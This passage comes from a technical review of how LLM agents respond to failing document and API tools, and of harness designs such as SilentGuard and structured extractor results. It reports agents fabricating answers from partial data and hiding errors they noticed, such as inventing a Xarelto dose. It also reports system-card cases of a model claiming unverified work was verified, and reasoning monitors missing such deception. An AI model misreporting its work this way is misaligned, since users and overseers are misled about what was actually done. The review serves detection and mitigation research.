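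The wrong values did little measurable damage to the tasks. Two fault-free runs of the same task left the simulated system in the same state 63.3% of the time, compared with 60.4% for a run with a wrong value and a fault-free run. But this measure covers only changes to the system, not what the agent told the user. An agent that answers a question about a document may change nothing in the system, so this kind of test would not detect a wrong answer.

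### Why partial data leads to fabrication

Kaynar and colleagues gave four models 30 tasks involving real files, databases, a local web server and a command line. Each task had another route to the right answer in case a tool failed. The researchers collected 2,100 runs with a planned fault, using nine types of fault and three repeats. Claude Opus 5.5 graded the agents' final answers by comparing each one with the known correct answer.

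| Model | Fabrication | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 5.5% | 26.9% | 67.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 18.7% | 48.4% | 33.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.0% | 18.1% | 62.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.9% | 55.2% | 18.9% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 was correct almost as often as DeepSeek-V4 but fabricated more than three times as often. A developer who compared only their success rates would miss this difference.

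The fabrication rate also varied by type of fault. It was highest, at 38.3%, when a tool returned a shortened or altered result that looked normal, and ranged from 6.1% to 16.4% for the other eight faults. The 38.3% probably understates the problem, because the fault changed nothing in 84 of the 307 runs where it occurred, for instance because the result had only one row.

When the operating system denied access to a file, agents fabricated in 15.3% of runs and failed honestly in 78.1%. The type of fault explained about 6% of the variation in fabrication, and the choice of model about 4%. Both effects are real but too small for a developer to predict what will happen in a particular run.

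To find out whether the returned content caused the difference, Kaynar and colleagues ran 27 of the tasks again. They made the same tool fail at the same point each time and varied only the payload, meaning the content that the tool returned:

| Payload | Correct | Fabrication | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 42.0% | 35.2% | 22.8% |
| Valid but empty result | 55.6% | 19.8% | 24.7% |
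| Denial | 60.5% | 16.0% | 23.5% |

The honest failure rate hardly changed. The main difference was that agents that received a denial got the right answer more often, presumably because they looked for another route, which an agent has no reason to do if it doesn't know its data is incomplete.

How much a denial reduced fabrication, compared with partial data, depended on the model. DeepSeek-V4 fabricated in 25% of runs with partial data and never after a denial. Llama 3.1 8B fabricated in 37% of runs with partial data and 33% after a denial.

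Kaynar and colleagues found less fabrication among agents that retried more. On faults that retrying couldn't fix, agents that repeated a visibly failing call three or more times fabricated in 7.0% of runs, compared with 20.7% for agents that repeated it once or not at all.

When a tool returned partial or malformed data, agents repeated the call at most once in 91% of runs. The researchers see this as evidence of silent ingestion, where an agent accepts bad data the first time it receives it. But an agent could also notice the problem and switch to another source instead of repeating the call, so this figure overstates how often agents missed the problem.

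Cutting off a result doesn't always lead to fabrication. Sethi and colleagues, testing mainly Gemini 2.5 Flash, found dishonest answers in only 3.5% of cases under the main prompt when the result ended before the requested value. Their questions asked for a single value, such as an account balance, and its absence was detectable from the result. By contrast, when half of a sales table is missing, the remaining rows still add up to a believable total. The danger seems to depend less on how much is missing than on whether the rest is enough to produce an answer.

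### An honesty prompt and a monitor

Kaynar and colleagues told agents to report unavailable data and never invent a value. With this instruction, fabrication fell from 17.3% to 13.7% overall, and from 15% to 6% when the system denied access to a file. When the data was partial, it rose from 38% to 40%. An agent can follow the instruction only if it knows that data is missing.

They also built a monitor that combines ordinary code with a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Once an error has appeared, the monitor reviews each of the agent's steps and can send it advice. It also checks the final answer:

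- Code looks for the answer's main figures in the tool results.
- If the answer has no figures to check, the monitor asks the agent to restate it.
- If the task asks for a total, average or count, code recalculates it from the rows the tools returned.
- In the remaining cases, the model checks that the answer addresses the original question.

If an answer fails a check, the agent can revise it once. The monitor reduced fabrication from 17.3% to 10.8% and raised correct answers from 45.6% to 56.3%.

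The monitor helped less with partial data, where fabrication fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. Without the final model check, the rate was 40.7%, slightly worse than with no monitor. Partial data doesn't cause an error, so the monitor never acted in 224 of 324 such runs. Recalculating doesn't help because the code uses the same incomplete rows as the agent. In the run where an agent reported revenue of 32,000 from half a table, those rows do add up to 32,000. The code would need the original table's row count to catch the mistake.

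Some agents could fix an explicit failure themselves. When the researchers lifted their usual ban on changing file permissions, DeepSeek-V4's success rate on tasks with a locked file rose from 9.7% to 81.9%, while Llama 3.1 8B's rose only from zero to 4.2%. A capable agent might similarly install a missing document library if the error named the library and the sandbox allowed installation, though this experiment didn't test that.

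### When warnings help

Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) found in *When Tools Fail* that a warning could help a great deal. Their benchmark, ToolMaze, has 400 tasks with simulated tools for areas such as finance, travel and shopping. The tools can fail explicitly, by returning an error, or implicitly, by returning a normal-looking result with wrong content. A fault can be temporary, affecting only the first call, or permanent, affecting every call to that tool.

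Nine models tried the tasks with a standard prompt and with one that warned of tool failures and outlined ways to recover. These are the success rates for two of them:

| Model and prompt | Explicit, temporary | Explicit, permanent | Implicit, temporary | Implicit, permanent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, standard | 49.0% | 27.0% | 5.8% | 6.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, warning | 75.5% | 39.5% | 27.8% | 25.3% |
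| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, standard | 59.8% | 30.0% | 6.8% | 9.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, warning | 65.3% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 34.0% |

Without faults, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77% of the tasks and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 71%. Completion rates don't directly measure how often agents notice a fault, because completing a task takes more than noticing. The temporary faults come closest to measuring noticing, because one retry fixes them whether or not they return an error. With the standard prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 49% of tasks when these faults returned an error and about 6% when they didn't. Most of that gap probably comes from the agent not realising that it needed to retry.

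Larger models were only slightly better at recovering from faults. Across six models with downloadable weights, a tenfold increase in size went with a gain of about 18 points in ordinary task success but only 5 points in recovery. The trend is rough because the sample is small and the models come from different developers.

The warning in ToolMaze worked much better than Kraishan's instruction to check each result. Kraishan suggests that the disclaimer in the calculator test worked because the models had only one output to judge, while an agent also has a plan to follow. That can't fully explain why the ToolMaze warning worked better, since the ToolMaze agents were also in the middle of longer tasks. But the ToolMaze prompt did give more help. It warned that tools might fail and also explained how to recover.

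The kind of error may also matter. Zhu and colleagues give the example of a negative stock count, an implicit failure that a model can detect because the value is impossible. A model can also redo a calculator's sum. But a price that is 30% too high can look normal, and so can half a table. If this explanation is right, a warning would help an agent notice garbled text from a PDF more than a chart missing from a slide. None of these studies tested this explanation directly.

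Later papers, including *Outcome Monitors* (2026) and *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, have used ToolMaze to test software that alerts the agent to suspicious results.

### Does reasoning help?

The results of the two studies that looked at reasoning seem to conflict. Kraishan compared each reasoning model with the standard model from the same family on the same tasks and faults. The reasoning models treated the tool's result as a problem 9.3 points less often. They changed their next action 10.4 points more often but were no better at recovering.

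When Kaynar and colleagues stopped their agents from writing out reasoning before acting, fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6% overall and from 38% to 52% with partial data. It rose for all four models and all nine faults.

Kaynar and colleagues compared some written reasoning with none, whereas Kraishan prompted every model to work step by step and gave the reasoning models an extra thinking phase of up to 2,048 tokens, or roughly 1,500 words. Both results could be right if some reasoning helps and the extra phase adds little.

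They also measured different outcomes. Kraishan relied on what the agent said after the fault. If a reasoning model noticed a problem while thinking and simply made a different call next, the judge might have counted it as not noticing. That would explain why reasoning models stated fewer problems but changed plans more often. Kraishan acknowledges that the method would miss problems the agent noticed but didn't mention, but suggests that the thinking phase may help models find alternatives more than it helps them check results. The data don't show which explanation is right.

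Kraishan's comparison also combines all four faults. Explicit errors made up about 70% of the analyzed trials with faults, so the 9.3-point difference is weak evidence about silent failures. The difference was large only for Qwen3, at 16.6 points. For Claude it was 6.2 points and depended on the method of analysis, and for DeepSeek it was 4.0 points and not statistically significant.

Kaynar and colleagues' results are more consistent, but they don't measure noticing on its own either. Removing reasoning left the share of correct answers almost unchanged, while honest failures fell from 37% to about 29%. Reasoning may have helped agents notice bad data, or it may have made them more willing to admit they couldn't answer.

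The calculator tests also gave mixed results. Writing out its reasoning helped GPT-3.5 get more sums right despite the broken calculator, but it lowered the model's accuracy from 79% to 70% when the model only had to accept or reject the calculator's output. Sun and colleagues found that models often miscopied the equation in their reasoning and then rejected a correct result.

The evidence supports letting a document agent write out its reasoning before it acts, but not choosing a reasoning version of a model in the hope that it will notice more failures.

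### What this suggests about documents

Each payload in the experiment by Kaynar and colleagues resembles a common document failure:

| Payload | Fabrication in the experiment | Similar document failure |
|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 35.2% | A deck that loses its charts |
| Valid but empty result | 19.8% | A scanned PDF with no text layer |
| Denial | 16.0% | A missing library that the tool reports |

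This mapping is an inference, and the percentages aren't predictions for slides or PDFs. The order seems more likely to apply to those formats than the exact rates, which depend heavily on the models.

A spreadsheet that a tool cuts off halfway is almost the same as the partial data in the experiment. A deck without its charts is less similar, and the risk depends on the question. If a user asks for the South's growth rate in the invented deck, the agent can see that the text contains no such number. But if the user asks which region grew most, the agent could mistake the line about the West for the answer. The placeholder might alert the agent, although models often failed to object in the tests where researchers removed the image entirely.

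An empty result from a scanned PDF might be easier to recognize as a failure than an empty database result. A database query can correctly find no rows, but a 12-page report with no words is strange. The agent can only notice this if it knows that the file has 12 pages.

A missing library can produce any of the three payloads, depending on how the developer programmed the tool to handle it. That choice could therefore affect the risk of fabrication.

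Some document failures are more like Kraishan's plausible wrong values. For example, a PDF's text layer can map characters incorrectly. *The Last Mile of Coding Agents for Long-Document Tasks* (2026), which covers clinical trial protocols, warns that such files can produce "well-formed rows full of wrong characters". Its instructions tell the agent to test the text layer with a script before reading the page, even if the extracted text looks plausible.

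### Tests on document agents

A few experiments have tested agents on documents directly, some with newer models. In *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026), agents looked up values in datasheets, which list a product's technical specifications. The test software returned either empty content or text from the wrong datasheet. Across 100 runs with Claude and GPT-5.1, the agents answered in only 8, and all 8 answers were wrong. Kaynar and colleagues found a higher rate of wrong answers with empty results, but every call in these runs returned bad content, so the agents had nothing useful to base an answer on.

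Agents did worse when the content looked normal. In seven of the tasks with scanned Treasury records, the original document contained a wrong figure, which an agent could have caught by checking the totals. Tambi and colleagues report that agents, including recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5, succeeded in 24% of attempts at these tasks, compared with 41% for the others. Most of the failed attempts repeated the printed figure. Seven tasks is a small sample, and these tasks may also have been harder in other ways.

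One extra step can determine whether a coding agent notices a problem. In Li's tests, an agent avoided a misleading answer if it applied a cell's number format or opened the part of the file that held the footer. Li found that results depended more on how thoroughly an agent inspected the file than on which model it used. The same agent could get a document right in one trial and wrong in the next because it chose its tools again each time.

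In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models from 2025 or earlier. They gave the agents tools for reading text files, PDFs and other documents, made the tools return error messages, and stopped the agents from writing their own code to open the files. On average, the agents failed to report the error in 62.5% of runs, ranging from 27.5% for GPT-4.1 to 97.5% for Kimi K2. When the tools worked but the file didn't contain the answer, the average was higher, at 76.4%.

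The 62.5% is compatible with Kraishan's finding that agents treat 91.3% of explicit errors as a problem, because Kraishan measured the agent's immediate reaction, while Guo and colleagues looked at what it finally told the user. Their logs show that some agents had noticed the problem. One agent, searching for a patient's dose of Xarelto, a blood thinner, recorded "Dose found: None" but then gave the user a specific dose.

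## Do agents report the failures they notice?

As the Xarelto case shows, an agent can notice a failure without reporting it, so better detection doesn't guarantee an honest answer.

The most detailed evidence comes from *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, a November 2026 study by researchers at Virginia Tech and the biotech company Genentech. They built a harness called SilentGuard, which checks tool results and can withhold those that fail. The tools were APIs, which let a program request data from a service, rather than document readers.

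### A check that exposes a wrong count

In the main test, agents had to count how many of the 400 records in a catalogue matched two or three conditions. In one task, they had to count the tumour samples that had passed quality control. The catalogue returned only a number, so an agent couldn't inspect the records. The researchers introduced faults, such as making the catalogue ignore one of the conditions. Each faulty response looked successful, and repeating the request gave the same wrong number.

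SilentGuard detects such faults by asking the API two related questions. Suppose that 120 samples passed quality control, of which 45 are tumour samples and 75 are not. These numbers are invented:

| Request | Working API | API that ignores the sample type |
|---|---|---|
| Passed, tumour | 45 | 120 |
| Passed, not tumour | 75 | 120 |
| Passed | 120 | 120 |

The first two counts should add up to the third. With the working API, 45 + 75 = 120. With the faulty one, 120 + 120 = 240, so something is wrong, although 120 looks like a perfectly reasonable answer on its own. In general, for a set of filters F that includes a condition C:

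N(F) + N(F with C reversed) = N(F without C)

N is the count the API returns. The harness repeats the test for each condition, which takes up to six extra requests per count. The harness doesn't need the right answer to run the test.

The check misses faults when the counts still add up. If the API also counts "tumor-adjacent" samples as tumours, it might return 60 for tumours and 60 for the rest. Those add up to 120, so the wrong count passes.

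### Warning, permission and enforcement

The researchers tested seven open models, meaning models with downloadable weights. They compared several ways of using the check:

| What the harness does | Wrong answers | Range across models | "Cannot be determined" or no count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 74.0% | 32–87% | 9.6% |
| Warns the agent | 70.1% | 19–87% | 15.9% |
| Warns and permits "cannot be determined" | 18.2% | 0–59% | 76.8% |
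| Withholds the count (SilentGuard) | 1.7% | 0–3.7% | 95.8% |

In runs with a fault, a warning alone hardly helped, even though it told the agent that the count had failed a check. Permission to decline to give a number didn't help alone either. When the researchers gave agents this permission and told them that APIs can return wrong data, but provided no check, 73.3% of answers were wrong. Agents needed both a reason to doubt the particular count and an acceptable alternative to reporting it.

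The agents noticed the warnings. Their average stated confidence was 1.00 in runs without a fault and 0.43 after a warning from an earlier version of the check. But they still reported the suspect count in 64.4% of the runs with that warning.

In another version, a separate model saw the results of the extra requests, judged each run, and passed its verdict to the agent. It flagged 82.4% of the runs that had a fault. In 77.4% of the flagged runs, the agent reported the flagged count anyway. Agents might behave differently when they work out for themselves that a count is wrong, rather than being told by another model.

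Some of these agents were more honest than their scores show. About 40% of the wrong answers given after a warning mentioned the warning, and the other 60% or so gave a number with no hint of a problem. The grading counts both kinds as wrong, although a user who reads "120, but this result failed a consistency check" is better off than one who reads only "120".

Blocking suspect results worked only when the harness had good evidence. When the judge had the API's response but not the extra requests, blocking the results it flagged left 70.8% of answers wrong. Adding the extra requests reduced that to 6.1%.

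Whether the agent could still see the rejected count also affected its answers. With a version of the harness that accepted only counts that had passed the check but left the rejected count in view, 8.8% of answers were wrong. In about half of those cases, the agent kept changing its request until some other query passed, then reported that query's count. SilentGuard removes the rejected count and tells the agent not to guess. If the agent twice submits a count that hasn't passed, the harness answers that the count can't be determined.

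### Results for GPT-5.6

The researchers later ran some of the same tests on three OpenAI models from July 2026: GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship, and the cheaper Terra and Luna. The table gives the share of wrong answers in runs with a fault:

| Model | No check | Warning | Warning and permission | SilentGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.4% | 11.3% | 2.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 62.3% | 53.9% | 35.9% | 0.2% |
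| GPT-5.6 Luna | 59.0% | 63.2% | 45.1% | 1.4% |

Sol had the highest rate without a check and by far the lowest with a warning. It seems to have mainly lacked evidence, since it usually acted on the warning. Terra and Luna often reported the suspect count even when they were allowed to decline.

Warnings also made these models less accurate when nothing was wrong. They answered correctly in 92.1% of runs without a check and 71.8% with the warning system on. This is odd, because the check shouldn't flag a correct count. The models ran on Genentech's internal platform, and company policy prevents the researchers from releasing the logs, so outsiders can't look for the cause.

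Asking the models to run the check themselves was worse. They gave few wrong answers, 4.5% on average, but their accuracy when there was no fault fell to 20.4%, compared with 98.1% with SilentGuard. The researchers suspect that the models mostly refused to answer.

GPT-5.6 is no longer OpenAI's newest model, and the study didn't include the leading models from Anthropic or Google. Sol's result suggests that the most capable models may need enforcement less than others do, but it comes from one model on one kind of task.

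### What withholding costs

SilentGuard mostly prevents wrong answers by giving no answer. In runs with a fault, the seven open models' share of correct answers fell from 16.4% to 2.4%. Some of the lost answers were right because the fault hadn't affected them. For example, one fault made the API ignore the word NOT, which broke the harness's extra requests but usually left the agent's own count correct.

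Whether this is a good trade depends on how common faults are and how much a wrong answer costs. If a quarter of calls are faulty, an unguarded agent answers about 90 tasks in 100 and gets 22 of them wrong. With SilentGuard it answers 67 and gets about 2 wrong. The researchers also compared methods with a simple score:

score = correct answers − λ × wrong answers

λ is the harm of a wrong answer relative to the benefit of a correct one. In runs with a fault, SilentGuard lowers the rate of correct answers by 14.0 points and the rate of wrong answers by 72.3 points. It therefore scores higher if λ is above 14.0 / 72.3, or about 0.2. For most questions about a contract or a set of accounts, λ is surely higher than that.

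The advantage is smaller for unfamiliar faults. After finishing the method, the researchers wrote six new kinds of fault and ran the harness on them without a model. Wrong answers fell from 61.1% to 24.5%, but correct answers also fell, from 38.9% to 19.0%. All the remaining wrong answers came from faults that the check can't detect.

They also tried a harness that repairs the count by calculating it another way. Agents using it gave the correct count in 57.3% of runs on the faults it was designed for. On the six new kinds of fault, the harness returned 102 wrong counts in 216 tasks and marked 49 wrong repairs as verified. A wrong count marked as verified may be worse for a user than one without that label.

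Agents recovered much more often when the harness could identify the mistake. The researchers gave the seven open models documentation for nine real public APIs, with one filter misnamed. These APIs ignore unrecognised filter names, so the chemistry database ChEMBL, for example, returned a count of 2,921,148 instead of the correct 4,225.

Without a check, 89.8% of answers were wrong and 3.5% were correct. Before sending each request, SilentGuard compared its filters with the API's published list and rejected unknown names. Wrong answers fell to 21.3%, and correct ones rose to 69.5%. This comparison alone did as well as the full system. It replaced a silent failure with an explicit one that the agent could fix, much like an error message that names a missing library.

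### The incentive to guess

The SilentGuard researchers cite *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) to explain why the agents prefer to give a number. They argue that models guess because training and scoring reward a guess over an abstention.

The same score shows how this works. Suppose a model is right with probability p, and abstaining scores zero. Its expected score for answering is:

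p − λ(1 − p)

Answering is worthwhile if p is greater than λ / (1 + λ). If a test counts only correct answers, λ is zero, and even a wild guess is better than admitting ignorance. If a wrong answer loses as many points as a correct one gains, λ is 1, and the model should answer only when it is more than 50% sure.

After a warning, agents are 43% confident on average. At that confidence, the expected score for answering is 0.43 under the first rule and −0.14 under the second. A model trained under the first rule would learn to answer with the number. In runs with a fault, SilentGuard also scores lower than no guard under that rule, because it produces fewer correct answers.

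OpenAI has a related explanation for deception in its own models. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for successful attempts, so the model may learn to sound confident or trick an imperfect grader even when its reasoning shows doubt.

The large effect of permission in the SilentGuard tests fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. Models may also report a number simply because the question asks for one. In those comparisons, the researchers changed the prompt and the harness, not the rewards used to train the models. Changing the rewards would be a better test, and OpenAI has done something close to that.

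### OpenAI's broken-tools test

OpenAI's older reasoning models tended to invent information when a tool was unreliable. Partly to correct this, OpenAI rewarded gpt-5-thinking for admitting failure during training. In some training tasks, it deliberately disabled the model's tools or made them return error codes.

It then tested the model with a broken browsing tool. In the version that OpenAI described in December 2025, the questions require browsing and every call to the tool returns an error. The published rates of deceptive answers are:

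| Model | Deceptive answers |
|---|---|
| o3 | 61% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 9.4% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 9.1% |

As with the chart questions, the last two figures are from December and may not be comparable with the first two. This doesn't affect the large drop from o3 to gpt-5-thinking, because OpenAI published both figures together in August.

A tool that returns an error on every call fails explicitly. If o3 responded to errors as most models do, it would usually have noticed them, and much of the 61% would be cases where it noticed the errors but didn't report them. But the test doesn't separately measure whether o3 noticed the errors.

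The training closely resembled the test, so it may have improved honesty less in general than on the test. On AbstentionBench, a set of questions that a model should decline to answer, gpt-5-thinking abstained on 53% and o3 on 44%. Results from the later models also show that a model may report one kind of failure but not another. GPT-5.2 Thinking did as well as GPT-5.1 Thinking with the broken browser, but much worse when OpenAI removed the charts from questions about charts. On coding tasks designed to be impossible, the deception rate rose from 17.6% for GPT-5.1 Thinking to 25.6% for GPT-5.2 Thinking.

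OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes cases in which GPT-5.6 Sol noticed a tool failure but did not report it. OpenAI had another model read Sol's reasoning, but not its final answers, to detect misleading behaviour. In tasks with unreliable tools, this monitor missed more cases than it had with GPT-5.5. OpenAI reviewed the missed cases and found that Sol recognised in its reasoning that its tools were unavailable. Sol often treated the problem as temporary, considered workarounds or planned to tell the user, but its final answer could still present unverified work as finished.

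OpenAI picked these cases because the monitor had missed them, so they can't be used to estimate how often this happens. But they show that an agent can plan in its reasoning to be honest and then not follow the plan. Someone who checks only whether the agent noticed the error could wrongly conclude that all was well.

The same system card describes a case inside OpenAI where Sol edited a research draft to say that an equation had been computed and verified, though it knew this wasn't true. The script had been given the expected result instead of computing it. However, OpenAI predicted from simulated ChatGPT conversations that Sol would misrepresent completed work about 30% less often than GPT-5.5.

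Training has probably continued to help since then. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports a simple test in which a task would normally require a search but the search tool is unavailable. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention the missing tool in its final message ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. The ratio doesn't show how often either model fails, and the test differs from the one in 2025.

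OpenAI's products include an instruction to discourage this kind of deception, but OpenAI ran the Astra test without it. Users of those products may therefore see fewer such failures. A developer who builds a document agent on the same model would have to write a similar one.

### From wrong counts to missing charts

Document agents probably also notice failures without reporting them, because the omission happens when the agent writes its answer, whatever tool it used before. Tests by Guo and colleagues support this, since agents given broken file readers often didn't tell users about explicit errors. A missing PDF library that returns an error is also similar to OpenAI's broken browser, so training a model to report one failure would plausibly help it report the other.

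SilentGuard's low error rate is much less likely to carry over to document-reading tools. Its check works because it can send the API related queries whose results must add up. An extractor supports no such queries about a chart it has skipped. Running it again on slide 7 of the invented deck would return the same heading and placeholder, and nothing in that text has to equal anything else.

The study's tests with lists show a similar limit. When agents had to list matching records instead of counting them, the harness could check that every returned record met the conditions, but that check couldn't detect records the API had never returned. On unfamiliar faults, SilentGuard reduced wrong lists from 37.8% to 11.5%, but correct lists also fell, from 56.7% to 7.1%.

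Withholding is also harder with documents. In the count tests, the harness could remove one suspect number from the agent's view. Here there is nothing to remove, because the growth figures on slide 7 never reached the agent. The agent could still answer "the West grew most" from the sentence on slide 8. That sentence is accurate, and another question might need it. To prevent the answer, the harness would have to detect that the sentence doesn't support it.

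If the harness refused every answer about a deck with an unread picture, it would block good answers about the other slides, and many of those pictures are logos or decoration. When a check might be wrong, SilentGuard therefore only warns the agent. On ToolMaze, where it had no exact checks, it could only repeat the call and warn. Agents using SilentGuard completed 36.0% of tasks with silent faults, compared with 32.7% for the best combination of published methods tested. The difference came from temporary faults that a repeated call could fix, which don't include dropped charts.

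Some parts of a document allow exact checks, such as a table whose rows should add up to a printed total. For a dropped chart, the most relevant result is probably the one for a warning combined with permission to decline. A tool could return a warning that it hasn't read the picture on slide 7, and the developer could allow "the extracted text doesn't show this" as an answer. Kaynar and colleagues tested an honesty prompt that gave similar permission, but it didn't reduce fabrication from partial data, where agents had no specific warning. None of these studies tested the combination on documents, and the range from 0% to 59% wrong answers on API counts suggests that its effect would depend heavily on the model.

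## How can a document tool make its failures hard to miss?

A document tool is well placed to warn the model about a missing chart, because it has the file and the model doesn't. It can test its libraries before it opens a file, mark what it skips as it reads, and compare the extracted text with the file afterwards. Few tools do this. Zhao and colleagues found that every parser they tested returned well-formed output for every document, and none reported missing content.

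### Before reading: a start-up test

A start-up test runs the extractor on one small file per format and looks for text that the developer put there. It can be short:

```python
TESTS = {
    "pptx": ("chart.pptx", "South"),
    "xlsx": ("sales.xlsx", "410"),
    "pdf":  ("table.pdf",  "| East | | 260 |"),
    "scan": ("scan.pdf",   "invoice"),
}

broken = {}
for name, (path, expected) in TESTS.items():
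    try:
        if expected not in extract(path):
            broken[name] = "expected text missing"
    except Exception as error:
        broken[name] = str(error)
```

The harness can check once, in the same sandbox as the agent, which file types the tool can read, and add any failures to the tool's description, such as "Can't read .pptx files: python-pptx is missing". The model then sees these failures before its first call and doesn't waste a call discovering them.

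The test catches missing libraries and missing programs such as Tesseract. But if a weaker fallback can read the test PDF, the test passes even though the library or program is missing. The PDF above therefore has a table with a blank cell, which a weak extractor would probably get wrong.

The test adds a few seconds to start-up and requires maintaining a handful of files. It can't catch damage in the user's own file, a cloud service that goes down later, or a chart that the extractor skips by design.

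Hermes Agent has a similar but weaker test. Its developer, Nous Research, tells the agent in the PDF skill to use a Python installation that already imports the required libraries, but a library can import correctly and still fail on a file.

### During reading: placeholders and announced fallbacks

LiteParse, an extractor from LlamaIndex, puts a placeholder such as `![](image_p7_1.png)` where each image was. It also has an "off" setting that strips images entirely, which would remove the only clue that slide 7 of the invented deck had an image.

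Even the default placeholder gives an agent little reason to look further. A better one would give the picture's size and a way to see it:

```
[Picture not read: "Picture 3", covers 60% of slide 7.
 To view it, call render_slide(7).]
```

An image's size helps distinguish a chart from a logo. A logo that appears on all 12 slides of a deck is often a single media file, so the tool can mention it once. A line mentioning an image takes roughly 30 tokens.

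A tool can only add placeholders for what it recognises as a picture. LiteParse adds them for raster images, which are made of pixels, so a native chart exported to PDF would presumably not get one.

A tool can also drop text without warning. *Layout mode silently drops the text of blocks classified as "formula"*, a report by lsj6924, describes how the PDF extractor PyMuPDF4LLM classified signature blocks in legal documents as formulas and dropped their text. A maintainer replied that the tool deliberately treats formulas differently from pictures, because real formulas turn into nonsense as plain text. A placeholder for every skipped region, whatever its type, would at least have shown that something was missing.

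Fallbacks need a similar line. pkg.go.dev's *doctool* (2026) describes a document reader for agents that reads PDFs with poppler's pdftotext, Tesseract, or, on machines that lack both, a Go library. The tool also cuts its output at 32 KB. The documentation doesn't mention any message telling the agent which method ran or whether the text was cut. One line could report both: "Read with the fallback library because pdftotext is missing; tables may be misaligned; first 32 KB of 210 KB."

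Silent cuts are also common in public APIs. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* reports that six of 14 public APIs returned fewer records than requested, without an error, when a request exceeded their page limit.

### After reading: a coverage check

A coverage check doesn't depend on the extractor noticing what it skipped, because it makes a separate count from the file:

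| Count in the file | Compare with | Failure it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Pages in a PDF | Characters extracted from each page | Scans with no text layer |
| Sheets in a workbook | Sheets in the text | Skipped sheets |
| Formula cells | Cells with a value in the text | Totals that no program has calculated |
| Files in the archive's media and chart folders | Pictures and charts that the text describes | Dropped visuals |

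Listing the contents of a .pptx or .xlsx archive takes almost no time, but counting the characters on each page of a PDF means reading the file twice. Neither check catches misread digits.

According to Nous Research's *Document Extraction*, Hermes Agent's read_file tool reads only a PDF's text layer and puts a warning above the text if more than 20% of the pages, or at least 10 pages, yield no text. In the documentation's example, 198 of 311 pages are unreadable. The warning lists each gap as a page range, labelled with the last text before it. For instance, pages 42 to 77 follow the heading "Antigua Maintenance Corp Bylaws", so an agent with a question about insurance can skip them.

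The warning also lists ways to recover. The agent can convert a few pages to images with poppler's pdftoppm program and view them. For many pages, it can use an OCR skill that requires an installation of about 3 to 5 GB. The warning includes an instruction not to run OCR on everything.

The thresholds miss some failures. A 45-page contract could lose nine scanned pages, exactly 20%, without a warning. A PDF export of the invented deck would also pass, because the title on slide 7 still yields some text.

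A bigger problem is that Hermes Agent silently skips the check if poppler is missing. A single line, "Coverage not checked: poppler is missing", would fix this.

### Error codes and next steps

GoClaw, an agent program that accepts files through services such as Telegram and Discord, has a tool that returns a specific code for each common failure. GoClaw's *Document Extract Tool* lists eight codes, including "password_protected", "corrupt" and "no_text". Where the remedy is obvious, the error includes a hint, such as trying again with OCR switched on for "no_text".

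Successful calls also return details that an agent can check, including the number of images and a list of warnings. By default, GoClaw makes at most 50 calls to a vision model per document, and it reports how many images it left undescribed because of that limit.

The image count doesn't show where the images are, and the list has no code for a missing library, which would presumably come under "extraction_failed". If no vision model is available, OCR also returns "no_text", so an agent that follows the hint will get the same error. GoClaw adds a warning in this case, which the agent needs in order to stop retrying.

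Hints like these seem worth including. *Outcome Monitors* tested warnings about suspicious tool results on ToolMaze tasks. Agents given a warning without a list of alternative tools did no better than agents given no warning. Restoring the list raised task completion by 11.4 points. More detail about what was wrong made no detectable difference, although the test could have missed an effect smaller than about 18 points. These weren't document tasks. A document agent needs some detail about what went wrong, since it can't render the right slide without knowing its number.

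### One result format

These pieces fit into a result with four fields. For the invented deck, it might look like this:

```json
{
  "status": "partial",
  "omitted": [
    {
      "where": "slide 7, under 'Growth by region'",
      "what": "picture covering 60% of the slide"
    }
  ],
  "next_step": "Call render_slide(7). If that fails, tell the user that this picture was not read.",
  "content": "<!-- Slide number: 1 --> ..."
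}
```

The workbook's missing totals fit the same format:

```json
{
  "status": "partial",
  "omitted": [
    {
      "where": "Sales!D2:D5",
      "what": "4 formulas with no stored result, e.g. =SUM(B2:C2)"
    }
  ],
  "next_step": "Recalculate the file with LibreOffice, or apply the formulas to the values shown.",
  "content": "## Sales ..."
}
```

The status can be "complete", "partial" or "failed". A tool should return "complete" only if all its checks ran and found nothing missing, so a skipped coverage check would make the result "partial". With MCP, a developer could set the error flag for "failed" and report "partial" in the text. The content comes last because a harness that shortens a long result often keeps the beginning.

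An agent that follows the next step in the deck's result will see the chart and can answer "the South". If rendering fails, the same field gives the agent an acceptable way to decline. The workbook's result helps less, because the agent can use it to calculate the totals but not the growth.

### Rendering pages as images

The main alternative is to skip extraction and give the model an image of each page. This avoids dropped text boxes, lost colours and missing charts, and it gives better answers in most tests.

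Pottanigari, Kharaghani and colleagues (2026), in *Text, Pixels, or Both?*, compared the two approaches at the software company ServiceNow. They gave four models from Google and OpenAI whole documents of up to 50 pages, as text, as images or as both. One set consisted of ServiceNow's own support articles and the other of longer public PDFs. These are the averages:

| Input | Correct, support articles | Correct, public PDFs | Cost per 100 questions | Seconds per question |
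|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 63.0% | 57.1% | $1.48 | 3.7 |
| Page images | 69.8% | 65.6% | $2.78 | 7.0 |
| Both | 72.3% | 64.2% | $3.51 | 7.3 |

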